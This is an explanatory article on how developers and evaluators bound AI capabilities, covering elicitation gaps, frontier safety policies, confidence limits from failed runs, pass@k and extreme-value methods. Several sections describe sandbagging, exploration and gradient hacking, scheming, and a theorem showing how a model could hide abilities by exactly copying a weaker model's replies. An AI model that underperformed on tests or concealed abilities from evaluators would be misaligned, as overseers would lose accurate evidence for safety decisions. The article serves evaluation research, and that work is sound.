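# Estimating upper bounds on what AI systems can do, and checking them independently

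## What an upper bound on capability is and who relies on it

An upper bound on an AI system's capability is a claim that the system cannot do more than a stated amount. A typical claim is that a language model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make such claims when they argue that a model is safe to release. Regulators, customers and outside researchers then have to decide how much to trust them.

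Testing supports upper bounds on capability only indirectly. A test records what a model did on one occasion, with one set of instructions and tools, but a safety decision usually depends on what the same model might do later, for someone else, with better tools. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference, and some comes from terms that people in the field use loosely.

### Capability and elicitation

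*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by Harding and Sharadin, draws on philosophers' work on human abilities to propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether a model is an agent. Their account is stricter than ordinary speech, in which a model "can" do whatever somebody has seen it do. The word "reliably" excludes luck. In their example, a program that picks every word at random has some chance of printing the right answer to any question, but very few claims about its abilities would be true. How often a model must succeed depends on the task, and for some harmful outputs a single success may be enough to worry about.

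They also define the model narrowly, as the trained network with its fixed parameters. The prompt's wording, the method of choosing each next word and the software around the network are background conditions, and changing them can change the score without changing the capability.

Elicitation is the work of improving those conditions until the model performs as well as it can. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to split a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and sampling many answers and keeping the best. They also include scaffolds, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Developers can go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it more on the specific task. The Institute cites research estimating that elicitation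 improves performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation of the same model would reach. It can be very large, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) show in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, tested on buffer overflows, a class of memory error that attackers exploit. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The gap was therefore at least 66 percentage points, and it could not be inferred from the first score. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models, trained for this kind of work,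 might depend less on scaffolding, so the 66 points are no guide to the gap for a 2026 model. Even so, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers.

### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound is a level of performance that a model has been shown to reach. One success establishes it, at least for the task tested. An upper bound is a level that someone claims the model does not exceed. No single result can establish this claim. Each further failure to exceed the level makes it a little more credible, but one clear success at any later time, by anyone the claim covers, can refute it.

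It is also easy to give an upper bound that is true but useless. No model succeeds in more than 100% of attempts, so 100% is a true upper bound on any success rate. A developer who wants to base a decision on a bound needs one that is low as well as true, but each assumption used to lower it could be wrong and make the bound false.

An upper bound on capability has a definite meaning only if it specifies the task, the user, the user's budget, the date and the confidence. Suppose a developer builds a practice network of ten computers, gives a model an ordinary employee's login and a command line, and instructs it to take control of the payroll server. The model fails in all fifty runs, each costing $50 in computing, and the developer writes in the release report, "The model cannot carry out network intrusions."

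The term "network intrusions" covers far more than breaking into one payroll server. The practice network may have had unusually few weaknesses, or the model may have completed nine of the ten steps each time and got stuck on a quirk of the last one. Barnett and Thiergart observe that real tasks do not come from a standard test set, so a score predicts results on similar test items much better than results in the world. A usable claim about the task specifies the starting point, the goal and the type of network.

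An upper bound also depends on who is using the model, so a bound for a curious student does not carry over to an intelligence service. Nobody helped the model in the fifty runs, but a professional who attacks networks to find their weaknesses could read the log of a failed run, find the mistake and restart the model from there. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might produce malware with a model that cannot produce it alone. The AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their expertise in the field and their access to computing.

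An attacker with more money can make more attempts. Suppose the model's true success rate on the payroll task is 2% and the runs are independent. The probability that all fifty of the developer's runs fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so that result would not be unusual. An attacker who spent $5,000 on a hundred runs would get in at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly counts the budget, such as a limit on queries, among the conditions that define an evaluation.

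The date matters because the tools around a model improve while its parameters stay fixed. By autumn, a newly published scaffold may let the same model finish the payroll task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says a developer probably cannot assemble testers who stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, and recommends repeating the tests periodically as methods advance. Retesting works while the model stays secure on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. The developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

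Finally, the bound depends on the confidence level, because fifty straight failures are compatible with a range of true success rates. At 95% confidence, the highest rate in that range is about 5.8%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of failing fifty times in a row. At 99% confidence, the highest rate is about 8.8%.

With all five in place, the sentence in the release report would read as follows. As of 1 March, with the scaffolds public on that date, a user with no security training and $1,000 to spend will take over the payroll server of such a network in at most 5.8% of runs, at 95% confidence. But $1,000 buys twenty runs, and if each has a 5.8% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent runs will succeed about 70% of the time. The fifty failures therefore do not establish "cannot", since they do not rule out that a novice will probably get in.

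### Three claims under one name

The 5.8% is a statistical limit on a test score, calculated from the number of runs and failures. It applies to further runs with the same network, prompt and scaffold. More runs can lower it, and three hundred failures without a success would bring it to about 1%. But even ten thousand runs with a poor scaffold would not show how the model performs with a better one.

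The phrase "a user who has no training in security" adds a limit on what a given kind of user could extract from the model. The evidence for this limit comes largely from comparing one group of people with another. In the method Redwood Research describes, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the user, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it replaces. In its example, a hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept the principle but doubt that evaluators in 2024 met its conditions. They think that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret anyway. If the model's parameters leak, attackers are in nearly the same position as the evaluators.

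Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. Much of this conflict comes from a difference in scope, since Redwood's bound applies to particular models in a particular deployment, while Barnett and Thiergart deny a bound on everything a model could ever do. They still disagree about models that act without human direction. No human user sets the limit on what these models do, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system with aims its developers did not intend might use abilities that no tester had found. Redwood Research considers the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question that developers can sometimes answer well enough.

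An upper bound can also mean a ceiling for every model of a given size, including models that nobody has tested or trained. Researchers plot the scores of many models against training compute and draw a curve, called the capability envelope, that nearly all the scores stay below. If success at the payroll task lay far above the curve for small models, a regulator might decide not to regulate them. But the height of the curve depends on how the models were elicited. If better elicitation can raise scores as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, a small model with a good scaffold could exceed a curve drawn from plainly prompted models and match the scores it shows for models with up to twenty times the compute.

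### Safety policies and rule-out claims

Developers use upper bounds mainly in their frontier safety policies, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published such policies after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a sound policy should require a developer to have stated protections in place when an indicator of risk reaches a threshold, and to pause if it cannot provide them. A rule-out claim is a developer's statement that a model is below such a threshold, where those protections are not required, and it is part of the justification for releasing the model. In a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, the claim takes the form of an "inability argument" that the model could not do the harm. A developer can also argue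 that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) summarises the higher one, Critical. A model reaches it if, with tools and no human involved, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The summary is fairly clear about the task and the human's role, but it includes no budget or confidence level and doesn't define "many".

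In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level, because preliminary results were too strong, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any activity with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. The precautions began when OpenAI could not establish the upper bound, about three weeks before it was ready to assert that the model had the capability.

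Few policies give outsiders such a clear threshold to check. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because the thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable". The grades cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Still, when a threshold has no measurable condition, nobody can disprove a rule-out claim about it.

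### What developers gain from each estimate

A high estimate of a model's dangerous abilities brings expense and delay, which a developer with a low estimate has less reason to accept. Help Net Security reports that under OpenAI's rules, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*.

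Companies have the opposite incentive when they measure useful ability. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 with a Critical rating, it also advertised a score 15 percentage points above the previous Terra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at about a third of the cost. Help Net Security reports that Terra scored 50.3% at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line problems, against 21.5% for its predecessor. Command-line skill helps both administrators and intruders, so the advertised ability overlaps with the dangerous one. A company has much more reason to run the model at maximum effort on a benchmark whose results it wants to publish than on a test it hopes the model will fail.

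Within two months, OpenAI gave two models the high rating it had an incentive to avoid, so the incentive alone does not determine the rating. But those months were unusual. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the company's security incident with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the early Astra results as signs of growing risk, and a low estimate would have been hard to defend at the time. A developer also has reasons to err on the high side, since a harmful release could harm it far more than a delay would.

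Competition adds to the pressure for low estimates. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it proposes shared capability thresholds so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the group. The companies' internal checks are also weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Judging by their published policies, most of these companies have no senior officer whose job is to question a low estimate before the company acts on it.

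## Why a failed test does not show that an ability is absent

Developers have relied mainly on inability arguments so far, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), so much of their case for safety depends on what a failed test can prove. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break such an argument into premises. A red team works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that cannot do them could not cause the outcome either. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. To conclude that the system cannot cause the outcome, the developer must also assume that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks, and that the red team can compete with the users and the system at finding dangerous strategies.

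### From one failure to "cannot"

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a developer cannot show through testing that an AI system lacks an ability. A system has an ability if some combination of prompt, tools, budget and further training works, so one success proves it. Showing that the ability is absent would require showing that no combination would work, and a failed run tries only one.

A limited search could still support the claim that an ability is absent if the testers had a principled way to tell when they had found the best combination, but Barnett and Thiergart deny that they do. Scores may stop rising because the model has reached its limit or because the testers have run out of ideas, and a plateau does not show which. Barnett and Thiergart point out that scores for an unchanged model often climb steadily as people improve the setup, even on benchmarks without a sudden jump like the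 one Naptime produced.

Testing the parts of a task separately doesn't solve the problem. A model can learn a skill during the task from the examples and error messages in its input (in-context learning). A model that can do most steps of an intrusion may learn the missing one while attempting it. Barnett and Thiergart think even a model that narrowly fails every step when tested on each separately could learn them this way. Testers can also only check for dangers they have thought of. A language model trained on genomic data as well as text, for instance, might spot biological threats that humans miss.

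A failure is still evidence, and its weight depends largely on how often the tests would reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If the tests would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would reveal it only half the time, a failure lowers it to about 33%. Barnett and Thiergart's argument implies that nobody knows this detection rate.

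Redwood Research describes how to estimate the rate by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the tests recover it. But a model that researchers didn't train to hide an ability might hide it differently. Researchers also can't run this check on abilities that nobody knows how to bring out.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

Barnett and Thiergart's argument concerns the effort testers put into the model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, instead examines the evaluator, which grades the replies and may be a person, a program or another language model. Mahran derives a limit on testing from the principle that an evaluator cannot grade a difference it cannot detect.

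The theory describes any system by its partition, which groups together the possible inputs that the system cannot tell apart. A model is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart any two inputs that the evaluator can.

For example, an evaluator might test a model on four short programs. Programs 1 and 2 run properly, and programs 3 and 4 crash. Programs 2 and 4 also contain a hidden flaw that an intruder could exploit. The evaluator sees only whether a program crashes, so it sorts them into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The model can tell all four apart. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends the model an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. If it sends program 2, it will accept either 1 or 2.

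Now suppose the model hides its ability to see the flaws. It returns program 1 whenever it receives program 1 or 2, and program 3 whenever it receives program 3 or 4. The table compares this model with three weaker ones.

| What the model can tell apart | Replies to programs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four programs, but it hides this | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Passes on all four |
| Only whether a program crashes | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Passes on all four |
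| Only whether a program has the hidden flaw | 1, 2, 1, 2 | Fails on 3 and 4 |
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Fails on 3 and 4 |

The model that hides its ability gives the same replies as the model that sees only crashes, so the evaluator cannot distinguish them. The model that sees only flaws cannot tell program 1 from program 3, so it must give both the same reply, which will be wrong for at least one of them. It fails even though it sees the flaws that the evaluator misses, so a failure does not show that a model is generally inferior.

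The general proof works the same way. Let P_A(s) be the group in which evaluator A places an input s, and P_B(s) the group in which model B places it. If B is at least as sharp as A, then B's group determines A's, so there is a function h with P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). B can apply h, which discards every distinction that A does not draw, and return one fixed member of A's group. A then sees the same reply it would get from a model exactly as sharp as itself. If B instead confuses two inputs that A tells apart, it cannot do this, because it gives both inputs the same reply, and one reply cannot belong to two of A's groups. Mahran calls these results emulation from above and detection from below.

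Passing the test therefore shows that the model is at least as sharp as the evaluator, but not how much sharper. A better evaluator only partly solves this. Suppose the developer adds a tool that detects the hidden flaws, so that the person and the tool together can tell all four programs apart. A willing model can now prove that it detects the flaws by returning each program unchanged. A model that can detect them but keeps replying 1, 1, 3, 3 now fails on programs 2 and 4, and so does a model that can detect only crashes. Mahran proves that if a model copies a weaker one exactly, no evaluator that looks only at behaviour can tell the two apart, however sharp it is. Harder questions and better scaffolds make no difference as long as the copy stays exact.

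### Where the theory stops

Mahran's theorems concern discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A model may see that program 2 has a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A system that repeats its input passes the echo test perfectly, and Mahran accepts that it then counts as drawing every possible distinction. Most language models can repeat a short prompt, so in this sense they nearly always discriminate as finely as their evaluator, and there is little for detection from below to find. When such a model fails to take over the payroll server, the cause is usually a lack of competence, which the theory does not measure. The result about exact copying carries over better, since a model that can do a task can also fail at it.

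The theorem also shows only that a suitable set of replies exists, not that a real model could work them out, or would. To pass for a weaker model across a thousand intrusion tasks, a model would have to identify which tasks the weaker one fails and how. Researchers have trained models to approximate a weaker model's scores, which falls short of an exact copy. But Mahran notes that an inexact copy looks like some other honest model, unless the testers already know how honest models behave.

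To simplify testing, the theory assumes that the same input always produces the same reply and that nothing carries over from one probe to the next, so it does not cover an agent that keeps notes between tasks. A coarser model is guaranteed to fail only if the evaluator tests both members of a pair that the model confuses, and nobody can try every possible prompt. If replies vary at random, a coarser model has at most a one in four chance of passing on such a pair by luck. Five repetitions reduce that to less than one in a thousand.

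The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and nobody has yet tested its predictions. Its proofs are short and use standard mathematics. Its description of a language model as a set of exact groups is doubtful, because the distinctions in real models are noisy and come in degrees.

### Bounding what a person can do with the model

A narrower kind of bound avoids much of this problem. When the danger is misuse, the model's full potential matters less than what a particular attacker could get out of it, so testers only need to know whether their elicitation was better than the attacker's. Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation relies on this when it compares a red team with the users it stands in for. If the developer's red team has more people, experience, time and computing budget than the likely intruders and still cannot take over the payroll server, the intruders will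 probably fail too, even if more skilled users could get the model to do it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that companies that sign must use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

Better access can give testers an advantage over attackers. A developer can give its red team a helpful-only model, trained not to refuse, and let the team fine-tune it for the dangerous task. An outsider with an ordinary account has neither option, at least while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. The bound on capability therefore depends on the parameters staying secure. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that a determined state could steal a frontier model's parameters. Testers of an open-weight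 model have no such advantage in access, because anyone can download its parameters.

The testers must also think of every route that attackers might take, because an attacker needs only one that works. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that the 2024 evaluations overlooked important routes or failed to draw out the models' full abilities. Testers can't rule this out by counting staff and hours, because a hundred contractors with the same training may all overlook the same route.

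Outsiders cannot assess states' skills, but Barnett and Thiergart offer some reassurance. A highly skilled attacker may have little reason to spend effort on a model that is no better than its own staff. It would have a reason once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap to run in bulk. A model at OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity would be well worth a state's effort.

A bound on what human users can get can thus be sound for amateurs facing a well-guarded model, provided the model behaves the same way with testers as with other users. Withholding an ability from everybody does not undermine the bound, because attackers don't get the ability either. But if the model withholds it only when its input looks like a test, the red team's failure is weak evidence of what an attacker would get.

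### Bounding the system itself

When a system acts on its own, there is no attacker whose skills the developer could measure. Redwood Research uses the term generalization-bounding elicitation for attempts to put an upper bound on what a model might do when inputs in deployment "unlock" dangerous behaviour. In place of the real model, the developer tests a version that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one plausibly could. But this means comparing the testers' skill at bringing out abilities with the system's own skill at using them, and Barnett and Thiergart think the system might be much more skilled.

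Restricting the system's tools protects less against the system itself than against a human user. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that a highly autonomous system could obtain tools or access it was not meant to have. A developer who tests a model without internet access therefore cannot assume that the model will never get it.

Google DeepMind publicly tried to establish such a bound for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that, to cause severe harm, a model covertly pursuing its own aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review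 of this argument that took about four person-months.

They asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their verdicts on situational awareness followed the same pattern. They gave no probabilities because the inputs would have been too subjective.

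The argument was weak partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and had not made clear which tools and how much accumulated context the deployed system would have. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit for a public justification.

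### What a negative result has to assume

Hubinger (2023) explains in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that the assumption needed to trust a negative result depends on the type of test. If the testers only prompt the model, they have to assume that it is not gaming the evaluation, because nothing in the test penalises a deliberately wrong answer. They need to justify this assumption some other way, since a model could also game a second test of the same type.

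If the testers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, they have to assume there is no exploration hacking, in which a model avoids the winning approach and so leaves training nothing to reward. If they fine-tune on worked examples of the same task, they have to assume there is no gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it. Hubinger considers gradient hacking so difficult that tests based on worked examples would probably stay trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability.

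Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures. Worked examples are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and a model may do worse when it copies human demonstrations than when it uses its own methods. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers cannot train a model on examples that do not exist, such as examples of a class of security flaw that no human has discovered.

A 2023 forum post, *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, gives the optimistic view that existing training methods will nearly always get a model to do a task if the model is not wildly superhuman, can do the task, and leaves a result that people can check. The payroll server task is a good candidate, since anyone can check who controls the server. If the hypothesis is right, the detection rate for such tasks is high, and a failure after thorough training is strong evidence that the ability is absent.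 Mahran's theorems do not contradict this, because they concern a fixed model and training changes the model. The hypothesis does not cover tasks whose results people cannot check.

Mahran concludes that without such training, a safety case that argues inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperative, meaning that it knows the evaluator's standard and passes whenever it can. If a cooperative model fails the echo test, the failure does show that it confuses some pair of inputs that the evaluator separates. In an ordinary capability test, even a cooperative model's failure would not show inability, because a model doing its best may fail only because it lacks a better scaffold.

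Evidence that a model is cooperating with a test has to come from outside that test. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can come up with the idea of underperforming, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while passing hard ones. In January 2025, Redwood Research judged that models at the time could barely manage the reasoning needed to underperform deliberately, and probably not reliably. Those models are now nearly two years old, and the judgement becomes weaker as models improve at reasoning. The other two checks work only where testers know what an honest score would look like. Redwood Research concedes that sandbagging might go unnoticed when the ability is unfamiliar, such as a model manipulating its own internal states to fool a monitoring tool.

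In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected developers to move away from inability arguments in the long run, because systems will eventually have the abilities in question. The protections in one worked case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) already do not depend on such arguments. If a model can underperform deliberately, every statement about its capability carries "an unmeasurable error", so the case relies on checks of the code the agent writes and on physical safeguards that work whatever the agent's ability.

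## Upper limits calculated from test results

A developer that can assume a model is doing its best on a test can use repeated failures to calculate an upper limit on the model's success rate. The developer whose model failed to take over the payroll server in fifty attempts got its limit of 5.8% this way. The same calculation shows how many attempts are needed for a useful limit.

### No successes in n attempts

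Let p be the model's true success rate. Assume that p is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent, so one result has no effect on the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence limit at 95% is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Fifty-nine failures in a row rule out a success rate above 5% at 95% confidence, and nuclear engineers use the same count for tolerance limits in reactor safety calculations.

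The 95% means that if developers apply the formula to many models, the limit will be too low for at most about one model in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate lies below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. The guarantee fails if a developer tries several test designs and reports only the lowest limit.

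If ten attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 25.9%. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds for any number of attempts n, because the limit is the rate at which n attempts all fail only 5% of the time. An attacker who tries as often as the developer did could therefore be almost sure to get in, even though all the developer's attempts failed. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of getting in is at most 5%, the developer needs about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make, with no successes.

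Establishing a low upper limit is expensive. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, which would cost $150,000 at $50 a run. A single success among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

### Results from a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts by Anthropic's model, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model completed the attack in three of them and was the first to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the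 model completed it in six out of ten attempts.

When there are some successes, an exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. For three successes in ten, the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which three or more would occur that often. A developer who cares only about the upper end can put the whole 5% there, which gives the slightly lower figure in the last column. All the percentages are calculated from AISI's counts.

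| Model | Finished | 95% interval | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–30.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0–30.8% | 25.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 6.7–65.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 6.7–65.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26.2–87.8% | 85.0% |

These intervals are too wide to rank the models. Of the twenty attempts by the two Mythos checkpoints, nine succeeded, three by one checkpoint and six by the other. If both had the same true rate, nine successes would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement, because the April checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts. Counting completed steps also provides information that a pass-or-fail score does not capture. Opus 4.6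 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

Even the low end of the interval may be too high for a safety decision. At a 6.7% success rate, a model given ten more attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. More attempts would narrow the interval, but setting an upper limit of 0.1% would take 3,000 failures and up to 300 billion tokens. AISI also estimates time horizons, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. These estimates are least certain for the newest models, because those models complete nearly every task in the set.

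### At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, pass@k is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this growth for harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The experiment tested refusals more than ability, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

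The growth was also slower than the simple formula predicts, because the formula assumes a single rate and the rate differs between requests. If every request had a 1.6% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, about 99% of the requests would have produced one within 300 replies, but about a quarter produced none in 10,000.

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a set of tasks might have a 10% chance on every task, in which case its pass@10 is 65%. Or it might always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@10 is still 10%. Failures in the second case are correlated, because a model that fails a task once will fail it on every later attempt.

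Correlated failures can make an upper limit far too low. Suppose that 30% of company networks have a flaw that lets a model break in every time, and that the model always fails on the rest. A developer who builds one network and runs the model on it fifty times has a 70% chance of seeing fifty failures. The formula then gives a limit of 5.8%, even though the model can break into 30% of networks. The fifty runs are only one observation about networks in general. To get fifty observations, the developer would have to draw a new network for each run.

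Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised scores by 9.3 percentage points when the models got no feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. An intruder often gets such feedback, for example when a login attempt shows whether a stolen password works. Feedback can raise the success rate from one attempt to the next, and a formula that assumes a constant rate will then underestimate the risk.

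Drawing thousands of samples is practical for short replies but much less so for long attacks. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, draw replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it gives poor estimates for any kind of harmful answer that the altered model still rarely produces.

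### Extreme-value theory and finite endpoints

An attacker who can choose among many prompts will use the best one, so the maximum over prompts matters more than the average. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. The theorem concerns M, the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of M, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

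The three differ in how quickly very high values become rare, and are distinguished by a parameter ξ, the tail index. If ξ is zero (Gumbel), the probability of high values falls roughly exponentially. If ξ is positive (Fréchet), it falls more slowly, and a new record can exceed the previous one by a large amount. If ξ is negative (Weibull), the distribution has a finite upper limit.

To estimate ξ, statisticians use only the scores above a high threshold u. The probability that one of these scores exceeds u by more than y is approximately (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ measures their spread. When ξ is negative, this probability reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, so no score can exceed u − σ/ξ. For example, if u is 60 points, σ is 10 points and ξ is −0.25, the upper limit is 100 points.

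This estimated endpoint is very sensitive to error in ξ. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of scores above the threshold. With 100 such scores, the 95% interval for ξ in the example runs from −0.40 to −0.10. Even if the spread were known to be exactly 10, the endpoint could be anywhere from about 85 to 157 points. If the interval for ξ included zero, the data would not establish any endpoint.

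Some researchers assume from the start that an endpoint exists. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) argues on other grounds that a network's error typically has a finite maximum. Standard methods often fail to return a negative ξ, so the paper derives an estimator that always does. A developer who used it on capability scores would get an endpoint even if none existed.

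A bounded scoring scale can also produce a false endpoint. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) scored four models' replies to 30,000 prompts with a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. For one model, the most toxic replies' scores clustered near 1 and ξ was −1.01, which implies a very hard limit. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a maximum, ξ became −0.18, so most of the apparent limit came from the classifier's scale. Capability scores that stop at 100% can lead to the same mistake.

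Small samples caused another false result. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change ξ by 0.28, and a standard test of fit did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 31,400 prompts per model when the threshold keeps only the top 5% of scores.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

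Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory without looking for an endpoint. They test a few hundred prompts and try to predict how bad the worst of many thousands will be. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in the test.

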